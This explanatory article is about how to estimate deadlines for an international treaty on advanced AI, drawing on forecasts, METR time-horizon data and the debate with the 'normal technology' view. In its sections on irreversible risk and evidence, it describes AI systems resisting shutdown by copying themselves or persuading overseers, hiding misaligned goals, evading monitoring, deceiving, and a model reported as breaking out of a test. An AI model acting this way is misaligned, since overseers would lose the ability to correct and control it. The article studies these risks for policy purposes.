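# How to estimate deadlines for international cooperation on advanced AI

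## What is a deadline for an international AI agreement?

A deadline for an international AI agreement is the latest date by which states need a binding agreement on advanced AI in force, with working verification, to prevent an irreversible harm. Estimating it is like working out when to leave for an airport, where you start from the latest useful arrival time and subtract the length of the journey. For AI, the equivalent of that arrival time is the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent the harm. This point may come well before anyone can see the harm.

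States have no such agreement yet, though they have begun to talk. In July 2025 China formally proposed an international AI institution, the first major power to do so according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In the same week 22 political leaders signed the nonbinding *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time. The leaders asked members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain levels of capability. The United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories,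 according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

### Why national rules might not be enough

A government can regulate the AI companies on its own soil without other countries' agreement, but foreign developers may keep advancing in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, starts from the objection that a government that restrains its own industry may lose its technological lead to a foreign programme. US President Donald Trump has opposed calls to slow down because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead over China, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

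Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants a halt. They suggest that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years.

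In Gan's model, a leader that stops alone keeps its lead somewhat longer. The follower starts six months behind but takes twelve months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and less of that knowledge remains to absorb as the gap closes. Gan presents these numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as measurements. The argument for an agreement holds with either figure. If making advanced AI safe takes many years, six months and twelve months are both too short, and the cautious country has given up its lead for a brief delay.

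The rival has the same fear, which gives both sides a reason to restrain themselves together. Companies face a similar problem, because a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind its competitors without achieving much for safety. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that the world would do well to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, in a passage that Scientific American quotes. The pause Anthropic has in mind would therefore cover laboratories in several countries and depend on effective verification, according to a summary from Fudan University. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI has asked for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies have since urged the US government to back the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, according to The Decoder's *Frontier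 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which national rules could suffice without an international agreement. If the United States kept its lead through strong export controls on AI chips and very strong security around model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), it could control frontier development through domestic regulation, at least in the short term. This is a real alternative, but it works only while the lead lasts, and a six-month lead would leave little time.

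In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking the problem of verifying compliance seriously. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He still supports working with China on safety, alongside export controls. Some lawyers question whether international law should govern AI at all (*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance*, 2026).

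### Compute, automated AI research and superintelligence

An agreement between rivals needs something inspectors can count. The usual candidate is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. AI chips are easier to track than ideas because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit. Their draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

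AI models can still become more capable under a cap on compute, because better algorithms and data let developers get more out of the same number of operations. This is why the draft also restricts some research.

Automated AI research is AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human help. If it were complete, an AI system would design and develop its own successor, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement. "We are not there yet," the company wrote in June 2026. By September, Amodei wrote that the process had started across the industry. The two statements are compatible, since AI can take over a growing share of research long before it can do without people, but the difference between starting this process and completing it matters a good deal for anyone setting a date.

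Automated AI research could shorten the time that remains. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems carry out AI research and produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Their draft agreement is therefore meant to stop development before anyone builds a system that can automate the research. On that view, the agreement must be working some time before superintelligence exists.

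Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly refers to AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive domains. The Trump administration, however, prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China and a Chinese State Council text that calls the same thing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". So the American name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

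### From first talks to working checks

Governments first negotiate what to limit and how. If the talks succeed, their representatives sign a text. Signing a major arms-control treaty does not yet bind a state to its full terms. Each state must still ratify the treaty, confirming its consent through its own constitutional procedure. In the United States, this requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The agreement becomes legally binding when it enters into force, usually after enough states have ratified it.

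A signature alone can commit a country to very little. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries signed a declaration of principles on AI. Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) reports that only 70 countries supported it until negotiators added a clause making the guidelines voluntary, which won over several holdouts, including the United States. The US–Chinese dialogue is at an even earlier stage. The two governments agreed to exchange views and open a channel for reporting incidents, but they set no limits on development. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These steps may help a later negotiation, but none of them begins a ratification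 process.

The last stage is working verification. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence in another's compliance, typically by detecting violations. Some of these need no new technology. Inspectors with access to data centres could immediately count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. But most of the methods they review need years of research and development first. Governments could therefore bring a treaty into force and still have no reliable way to tell whether a known data centre was being used for a forbidden training run.

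*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) names START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, as perhaps the closest precedent, with detailed technical requirements and sophisticated ways to verify compliance. But START had a 15-year term and allowed a party to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. An AI agreement with similar terms could meet its deadline and then lapse while the danger remained.

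### The basic calculation

The simplest estimate is a subtraction:

**latest start date = point of no return − lead time − safety margin**

The lead time runs from the decision to negotiate until the agreement is in force and its checks work. The safety margin is extra time in case the talks take longer or the danger arrives sooner than expected. The latest start date is the last date on which serious negotiation can begin.

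Suppose that the point of no return falls at the end of 2032, that the lead time is four years, and that governments want a margin of one year. Taking off the margin gives the end of 2031, which is the deadline proper. Taking off four more years gives the end of 2027, and talks have to start by then. If the four years consist of two for negotiation, one for ratification and one more to get the checks working, the calendar looks like this:

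| Event | Date in the example |
|---|---|
| Serious talks start | End of 2027 |
| Governments sign a text | End of 2029 |
| The agreement enters into force | End of 2030 |
| Checks work (the deadline) | End of 2031 |
| Point of no return | End of 2032 |

These round numbers are for practice and are not forecasts, but they show how easily people can misunderstand each other. One person says that the world has until 2027, another says 2029 and a third says 2031, yet all three may hold the same view of AI and of diplomacy. The first means the date by which talks must start, the second the date by which governments must sign, and the third the date by which the checks must work. Reports of public appeals often don't specify which kind of date is meant. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a statement in favour of international limits, called for action to put such limits "in place" by the end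 of 2026, in the words of Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. A reader could take that to mean a signed text or a set of enforced rules, and the two may be years apart.

The latest start date is sensitive to every input. If the lead time in the example were six years instead of four, the latest start date would be the end of 2025, which has already passed. Governments in that position could still shorten the lead time, accept a smaller margin, or try to delay the point of no return. They could shorten the lead time, for instance, by paying engineers to develop verification before diplomats have agreed on anything, since the two kinds of work can overlap and the lead time ends only when both are finished. As for delaying the point of no return, Amodei argues that slowing down might give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of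 capability. If it did, the latest start date would be later by the same amount.

The subtraction also uses the same lead time no matter when talks begin, which is probably wrong. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely AI hardware is to spread and bottlenecks in the chip supply chain are to loosen, both of which would make monitoring harder. A government that starts two years late could therefore finish more than two years late. A public scare might instead speed up the diplomacy, although it would help less with engineering that nobody had begun.

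### Why a deadline needs a tolerated risk

Nobody knows the point of no return or the lead time, so each is better thought of as a probability distribution, a range of possible values with some more likely than others. Stating a single date leaves out that range and the fact that someone had to choose the date from it.

Two officials can share a forecast and still reach different deadlines. Suppose both see a 10% chance that the point of no return comes by the end of 2029 and a 50% chance that it comes by the end of 2032. For simplicity, they assume a lead time of exactly four years and leave out the margin. The official who accepts a 50% risk of being too late concludes that talks must start by the end of 2028. The one who accepts only a 10% risk concludes that they must start by the end of 2025. Their deadlines differ because they disagree about how much risk a government may run, which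 the forecast cannot determine.

A deadline such as 2031 has a definite meaning only when it comes with an accepted risk of being late, such as one in ten. A safety margin is a crude substitute for specifying that risk, because a one-year margin gives decent protection if the forecast is narrow and hardly any if it spreads over decades. The accepted risk can't be zero, because any forecast that allows some chance of a very early point of no return would then put the deadline in the past. Acting early also has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed halt would forgo beneficial uses of AI, give up the US lead and risk leaking sensitive information through the inspections.

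The subtraction suggests an order for the questions that follow. The first is which irreversible event to forecast, and the second is when the dangerous capabilities could arrive. The third is the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts, because it affects how much time separates the early capabilities from the point of no return. Next is the lead time, which includes both the time states take to negotiate an agreement and bring it into force and the time engineers and inspectors take to build the means of verification. Growth in compute follows, since it can shorten the time for which an agreement keeps working. Forecasters can then combine these estimates into a date and test the deadlines that campaigners, researchers and company heads have proposed. The next question is whether states should commit to a trigger instead of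 a date. A trigger is a measurable condition, such as a capability test result, that brings an obligation into effect whatever the date. The final question is what the estimates support.

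## What would make the risk irreversible?

Scher and colleagues list unstable economies, wars, large cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the possible results of advanced AI, and they think humanity could probably survive them. They consider AI systems that could permanently disempower humanity a greater danger because disempowerment is harder to reverse. An agreement signed after a cyberattack could still help prevent the next one, but no government could enforce an agreement after permanent disempowerment. The date to work back from is therefore the date on which people lose the ability to act.

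### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, wrote the forum post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) because people planning careers in AI safety kept asking how long they had. In his view, they should care about the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea. Ord's example was climate change, where the effects come so late that the world could pass a point of no return well before the damage occurs.

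Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could become too late to act before any AI system holds political power. A developer might have a superhuman system safely confined but not know how to give it the right goals, while other developers are about to build and release their own. Fairly weak AI systems might earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. AI persuasion tools might also damage public debate so badly that nobody can get governments to take the danger seriously.

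Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that economic growth might not speed up early enough to warn of a point of no return. Both would be effects of AI capabilities, but they may need different capabilities and follow after different delays. To speed up the whole world economy, AI would have to be cheaper than human workers, and companies would have to build new products and factories. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to guide a political faction. Kokotajlo also uses European colonialism as an example, since European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output only really picked up around 1850.

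The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano expects economic growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI takes much less time to turn into products than earlier technologies did. Kokotajlo calls his arguments inconclusive and accepts that the point of no return could come years after growth takes off. The colonial precedent shows that power can shift before output does. It isn't evidence that AI will follow the same pattern, but it is a good reason for governments not to wait for the growth figures.

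To set a deadline for a treaty, Kokotajlo's definition has to be applied to states, because a treaty depends on them and he was writing about the influence of a small group of researchers. States could lose the physical means of stopping dangerous AI, or they could keep the means but lose the will to use them. The deadline has to fall before whichever happens first. Kokotajlo also warns that influence may decline over several years and that the decline may have already begun. If the loss is gradual, someone has to choose how much of it counts as too late, just as someone has to choose how much risk to tolerate.

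### AI systems that people can no longer correct

The risk would become irreversible if an AI system could prevent its developer from shutting it down, retraining it or withdrawing it from sale, perhaps by copying itself to computers outside the developer's control or by persuading the people in charge to leave it running. People could then no longer fix their mistakes, and what happened next would depend on the system's goals. An escape might still be reversible if the system were weak enough for people to track down the copies. Against a strong system, a new agreement would help only if governments could still cut the power to enough data centres.

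Nobody may notice when humans lose control of an AI. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo says that a capable AI agent with the wrong goals might realise that its goals are wrong and conceal this until it no longer has to. A successful refusal to shut down would date the loss of control exactly, but too late to be useful. Governments would have to rely on weaker signs, such as models that evade monitoring during tests.

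### Automated AI research that feeds on itself

The risk is still reversible when AI systems start to improve their successors without much human help, because whoever controls the data centres can turn them off. But people then have less time to act. If the feedback loop took one year to produce AI far beyond human experts, a treaty that takes four years to put in place, begun at the same time, would be too late. An agreement signed after the loop started would help only if progress were slow or governments had prepared most of the checks beforehand. Anthropic accepts that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.

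Kokotajlo's 2020 post on GDP describes a possible scenario in which research tools improve so quickly that by the time one generation has affected the economy, developers have already built several better generations. At least one of these is dangerous enough to cause a point of no return soon afterwards. This is a reason to set the deadline before research is automated, as Scher and colleagues do. They cite independent experts whose median dates for automated research range from 2028 to 2033.

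The sign here would be a rise in the share of research that AI does, together with faster progress. It is easier to measure, though mostly from inside the companies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warns against equating a larger AI share with faster progress. Commenting on a chart that Anthropic published in September 2026, he argues that AI can complete more tasks without automating the whole research process, and that even automating the process would not necessarily speed up progress. The chart's highest level, which he reads as full autonomy on individual tasks, was still at 0%.

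### Release or theft of a dangerous model's weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them and passed them on, the developer cannot recall the copies. No one can regain control over who uses the model, but society may still be able to limit the harm. For example, software companies can fix the weaknesses that the model finds, and laboratories can screen orders for dangerous genetic material.

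How reversible the loss is depends on what the model can do. Kokotajlo thinks misuse by weak actors is mostly manageable, except for biological weapons, where attackers may have the advantage. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor are more hopeful even about biological weapons. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they note that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, all of which governments can make harder to get.

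An agreement signed after a model's weights are published or stolen could not retrieve them. The date of publication would be known exactly, but a theft may stay secret for a long time. The agreement could still stop the release of the next model and restrict the large clusters of chips needed to run many copies or train a stronger successor. Some small-scale use could probably continue, because even Scher and colleagues' draft exempts small holdings of chips from monitoring.

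### One state or company with a decisive lead

A lead is decisive when its holder can impose its wishes on everyone else. Kokotajlo argues that the initial advantage need not be overwhelming, since a conqueror can start small and build on each success. Hernán Cortés, for example, took two years to conquer Mexico. Once someone had a decisive lead, everyone else would lose their bargaining power. The leader could still choose to share the technology or restrain itself, so an agreement would remain possible, but only on the leader's terms and for as long as the leader wanted it.

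The gap between one laboratory's best system and the best systems elsewhere is the sign to watch. Kapoor and Narayanan say that rivals, particularly states, can match frontier capabilities within months, which suggests that nobody has a decisive lead now. But a lead of a few months could matter much more if automated research made each month worth several years of ordinary progress. Rival powers could also hide the gap altogether by keeping their best systems secret.

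### Political lock-in

Governments might keep all the physical means of stopping AI development and still be unable to agree to use them. Industry money could prevent agreement, as could persuasion tools that wreck public debate, or a regime that uses AI surveillance and propaganda to make itself impossible to remove. People can survive for generations under rulers they cannot remove, so an extreme concentration of power could be irreversible even though Scher and colleagues place it among the risks that humanity can probably survive. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

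After lock-in through money or opinion, an agreement would still work if states signed it, but they wouldn't sign. This is the easiest of these losses to reverse, because an election or a frightening accident could lead states to reconsider. No single measurement shows when this lock-in happens. Analysts could track how far public finances depend on AI companies, or how often proposed limits fail in parliaments, but they wouldn't know what level is too high.

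### How the choice of event moves the deadline

The table shows one imaginary future with invented dates. It subtracts five years from each date, four for the lead time and one for the safety margin. It leaves out political lock-in, which has no clear date.

| Event taken as the point of no return | Date in the example | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a dangerous model's weights | End of 2029 | End of 2024 |
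| Automated AI research starts to feed on itself | End of 2030 | End of 2025 |
| One company gains a decisive lead | End of 2031 | End of 2026 |
| People can no longer correct AI systems | End of 2032 | End of 2027 |
| Everyone can see that AI has taken over | End of 2035 | End of 2030 |

The latest start date moves by six years even though the forecast is unchanged. The choice of irreversible event also changes the deadline in published scenarios. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, *AI 2027* has AGI arriving by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. With a five-year lead time, talks had to start by 2022 if AGI is the irreversible event, or by 2025, the year the scenario came out, if the takeover is. In practice the lead time would change too, because an agreement to protect model weights needs different checks from one that limits training.

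Campaigns do not always specify which point of no return they have in mind. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns of potentially irreversible harm and says that time to act is running out. Its examples of possible red lines range from AI control over nuclear launches to AI systems that pose as human beings, and the campaign does not endorse any specific one. A ban on posing as a human could still be worth having if it came years late, but a ban on giving AI nuclear launch authority could not. No single point of no return could therefore set one deadline for the whole list.

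For an agreement to prevent superintelligence, the start of self-feeding research is probably the most practical deadline, because it may be the last event before the point of no return that outsiders could observe. If the feedback loop turned out to be slow, this deadline would be overcautious, and countries would give up some years of useful AI. Governments can also try to make events easier to undo. Kokotajlo's team proposes a US–Chinese agreement in which each side could disable data centres that the other had built since signing, so that if the deal collapsed, the two countries would not start a faster race with more compute.

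### The normal-technology objection

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any such cut-off exists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that the benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, not from building it, so a sudden advance in a laboratory would not immediately endanger the world.

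"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's large effects will take decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. The productivity gains from electricity came nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The delay is longer in safety-critical work. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, still expected the large effects to take decades when he spoke to Persuasion in 2026.

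Slow adoption gives people time to find and correct errors. Before an organisation trusts an AI system with important decisions, the system has to work reliably on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some leading models have already behaved deceptively. They regard this as an engineering problem and think developers have an advantage because they can examine the inside of the model. They want societies to be resilient enough to absorb shocks, including the theft of a model's weights.

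Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the arithmetic behind a deadline. A tolerated risk of one in ten is useful only if forecasters can estimate the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they can't, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They call catastrophic misalignment (an AI system causing disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show this. They also think that acting on a false alarm would do damage, because rules that confine powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power, leave many products exposed to the same flaws, and give only those companies' employees the access that safety research needs.

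This is a serious objection, but it has become more conditional. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that attackers do not have to wait for slow adoption and that the transition will not be smooth by default. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. His note on Anthropic's chart says that full recursive self-improvement is where human control can break down, and that it is arguably a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. He doesn't expect it soon, but he has named a possible cut-off. The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, a large gap when the main parties to an agreement would be military rivals.

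### What evidence would separate the two views

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including slow diffusion and the idea that policymakers can set speculative risks aside. Kokotajlo's best answer on diffusion is that AI companies are automating their own jobs first. A laboratory can use a new model for research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it. His answer on recoverable errors is weaker. He is right that an AI system that behaves well until it no longer needs to would pass every trial, but this also means that no test could refute the claim that a system will fail this way.

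Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view of where AI is heading with one about its speed and scale. Someone can accept that AI will eventually do most AI research but doubt that this will happen within a few years. A deadline depends heavily on speed, so evidence about speed would be most useful.

The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay Kapoor and Narayanan discuss, took average economic growth and unemployment below 5% as signs that AI was behaving like a normal technology so far. But Kokotajlo also expects the economy to look unremarkable until it is too late, so ordinary economic statistics like these will not show which view is right.

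We would learn more from the speed of AI research. Narayanan predicts that even when AI can do every task that people can specify precisely, people will still be needed for the work between those tasks. He points to software, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster. His view would look much stronger if AI took over most research tasks at a leading company and progress stayed steady for a couple of years. If progress instead became several times faster with few people involved, the case for a cut-off would be hard to reject. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, although Narayanan allows that the agents may overcome their limitations soon.

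*AI as Normal Technology* also predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions, and a clear and repeated AI lead in either task would weaken the claim that people using AI tools can keep up with AI. AI failures are harder to interpret. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. The incident showed that containment can fail before a product is on sale, but people also discovered the breach and could respond.

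Both camps want more of this evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency rules, incident reporting and early warning systems, and Kokotajlo wants companies to publish how they train their models. But the most convincing evidence for a cut-off is a sharp acceleration in AI research, and by the time that appears, there might not be enough time left to negotiate a treaty.

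## When could the dangerous capabilities arrive?

Governments need a forecast because they can't safely wait until AI research visibly accelerates. Forecasters can estimate when a capability will arrive by extending a measured trend, modeling the inputs to AI progress (such as chips and researchers), or combining many people's estimates. All three methods have produced dates that were badly wrong, some too early and others too late.

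The date to estimate is when AI will be able to automate AI research, but many published forecasts are for other capabilities, such as replacing programmers or outperforming experts at every kind of intellectual work.

### Extending a measured trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring a model's time horizon. The 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

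METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not the agent's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

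The original study put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. That estimate predates METR's March 2026 correction of a curve-fitting mistake, so it is best treated as the fast end of the range.

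METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours". For a model to do a working month of skilled labour, or about 167 hours, the horizon would have to grow from 16 hours by a factor of 10.4. That is about 3.4 doublings, since log<sub>2</sub>(10.4) ≈ 3.4.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
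| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | Spring 2027 |
| 7 months | 24 months | March 2028 |

The calculation assumes that the horizon will keep growing at a past rate, so the forecaster has to choose which one. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. The faster rate continued and many of his forecasts were too slow, as he describes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Growth might also speed up further. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 better than an accelerating curve, but Kokotajlo thinks the acceleration has since begun.

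### Why a long time horizon is weak evidence

METR's tasks can no longer settle that question because they are nearly too easy for the best models. The longest tasks in the original set take a person about 16 hours. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, they can't show where it would start to fail, so METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The true figure for Claude Mythos Preview could be well above 16 hours, in which case every date in the table would be too late.

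A company that wanted to hand a month of research to an AI system would also want it to succeed more than half the time. METR publishes an 80% horizon as well, which is the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time. According to Todd, it had reached three hours by April 2026. Getting from three hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 5.8 doublings, or about 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months. AI systems would therefore reach month-long tasks in March 2028 under the 80% standard, instead of spring 2027 under the 50% standard.

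The choice of tasks matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, the horizon seems to be only a third to a half as long as on METR's. If those ratios held for Claude Mythos Preview, its horizon in March 2026 was between five and 320 hours, depending on the work. At the low end, it was about five doublings short of the working month, and at the high end it had already passed it.

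A long horizon does not necessarily make an AI dangerous, either. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark the answers, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole. METR also compares its human testers to new hires who know nothing about the project, so a one-month horizon would not show that AI could do what an experienced researcher does in a month.

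The measure could also miss real dangers. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, considers persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity the important abilities in a system that might not follow human intentions. METR's tasks cover cybersecurity but are not designed to measure persuasion or strategic thinking. A government that relied only on the horizon for warning could overlook a system that was mediocre at long software projects but very good at manipulating people.

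### Modelling the inputs

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project built a model of what goes into AI progress. They estimate how quickly chips, human researchers and help from AI raise "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, and how much of it a given milestone needs. Unlike a simple trend line, the model can show what would happen if companies built data centres more slowly or if AI took over more of the research.

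The method assumes that enough of the inputs will produce the capability, and that assumption has been wrong before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that exponential growth would lead to computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists his forecast as a failure because by 2010 there were impressive narrow systems but none with general ability.

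The modellers have to infer how much effective compute a milestone needs, because nobody can observe it in advance. Their main milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They first tied this milestone to METR's time horizon. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

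In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the milestone will arrive. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the team prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A factor of 1 means no speed-up, so the team subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that the remainder would double every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

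The result depends heavily on the starting figure. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's own staff put their uplift at 4 on average, which gives an arrival date of September 2027 for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, taken from a METR study, was 1.04, which gives spring 2030. So disagreement about how much AI was helping in 2026 can move the forecast by two and a half years, even if everyone agrees about the future rate of growth.

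The horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in the result. The agreement is only modest support, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views. Eli Lifland, another of the modellers, also points out that the model does not treat training data as a separate bottleneck. Lifland had little trust in the team's earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone. He set his own median at 2030, and in August 2026 he still thought that date looked more accurate.

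### Asking forecasters, and grading them

Combining many people's estimates works if they know something relevant and their errors partly cancel out, but not if they all make the same error. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take years.

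Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Forecasts about the economy were more accurate, as most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

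Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record, with only one success among the five prominent forecasts it had settled by September 2026. One of the misses was Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, but even Narayanan now says that AI writes nearly all the code at many companies. A forecast that comes true a year late is still mostly right for the purpose of planning a treaty.

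Older forecasts missed by far more. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, expected machines to be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. These forecasts are good evidence that brilliant researchers can be wrong by decades, but they come from a list of failures only, so they can't show how often optimists are wrong. Simon and Minsky also had no measured trend to extend. For the next two or three years, the recent record is the better guide, and it suggests that typical expert forecasts of AI capabilities are too slow. It is less useful for judging forecasts for the 2040s, which nobody can check yet.

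### What changed in November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, scores on the company's version of a standard capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that a faster build-up of training compute had not caused the acceleration. Human researchers were still in control and mostly used the models as assistants.

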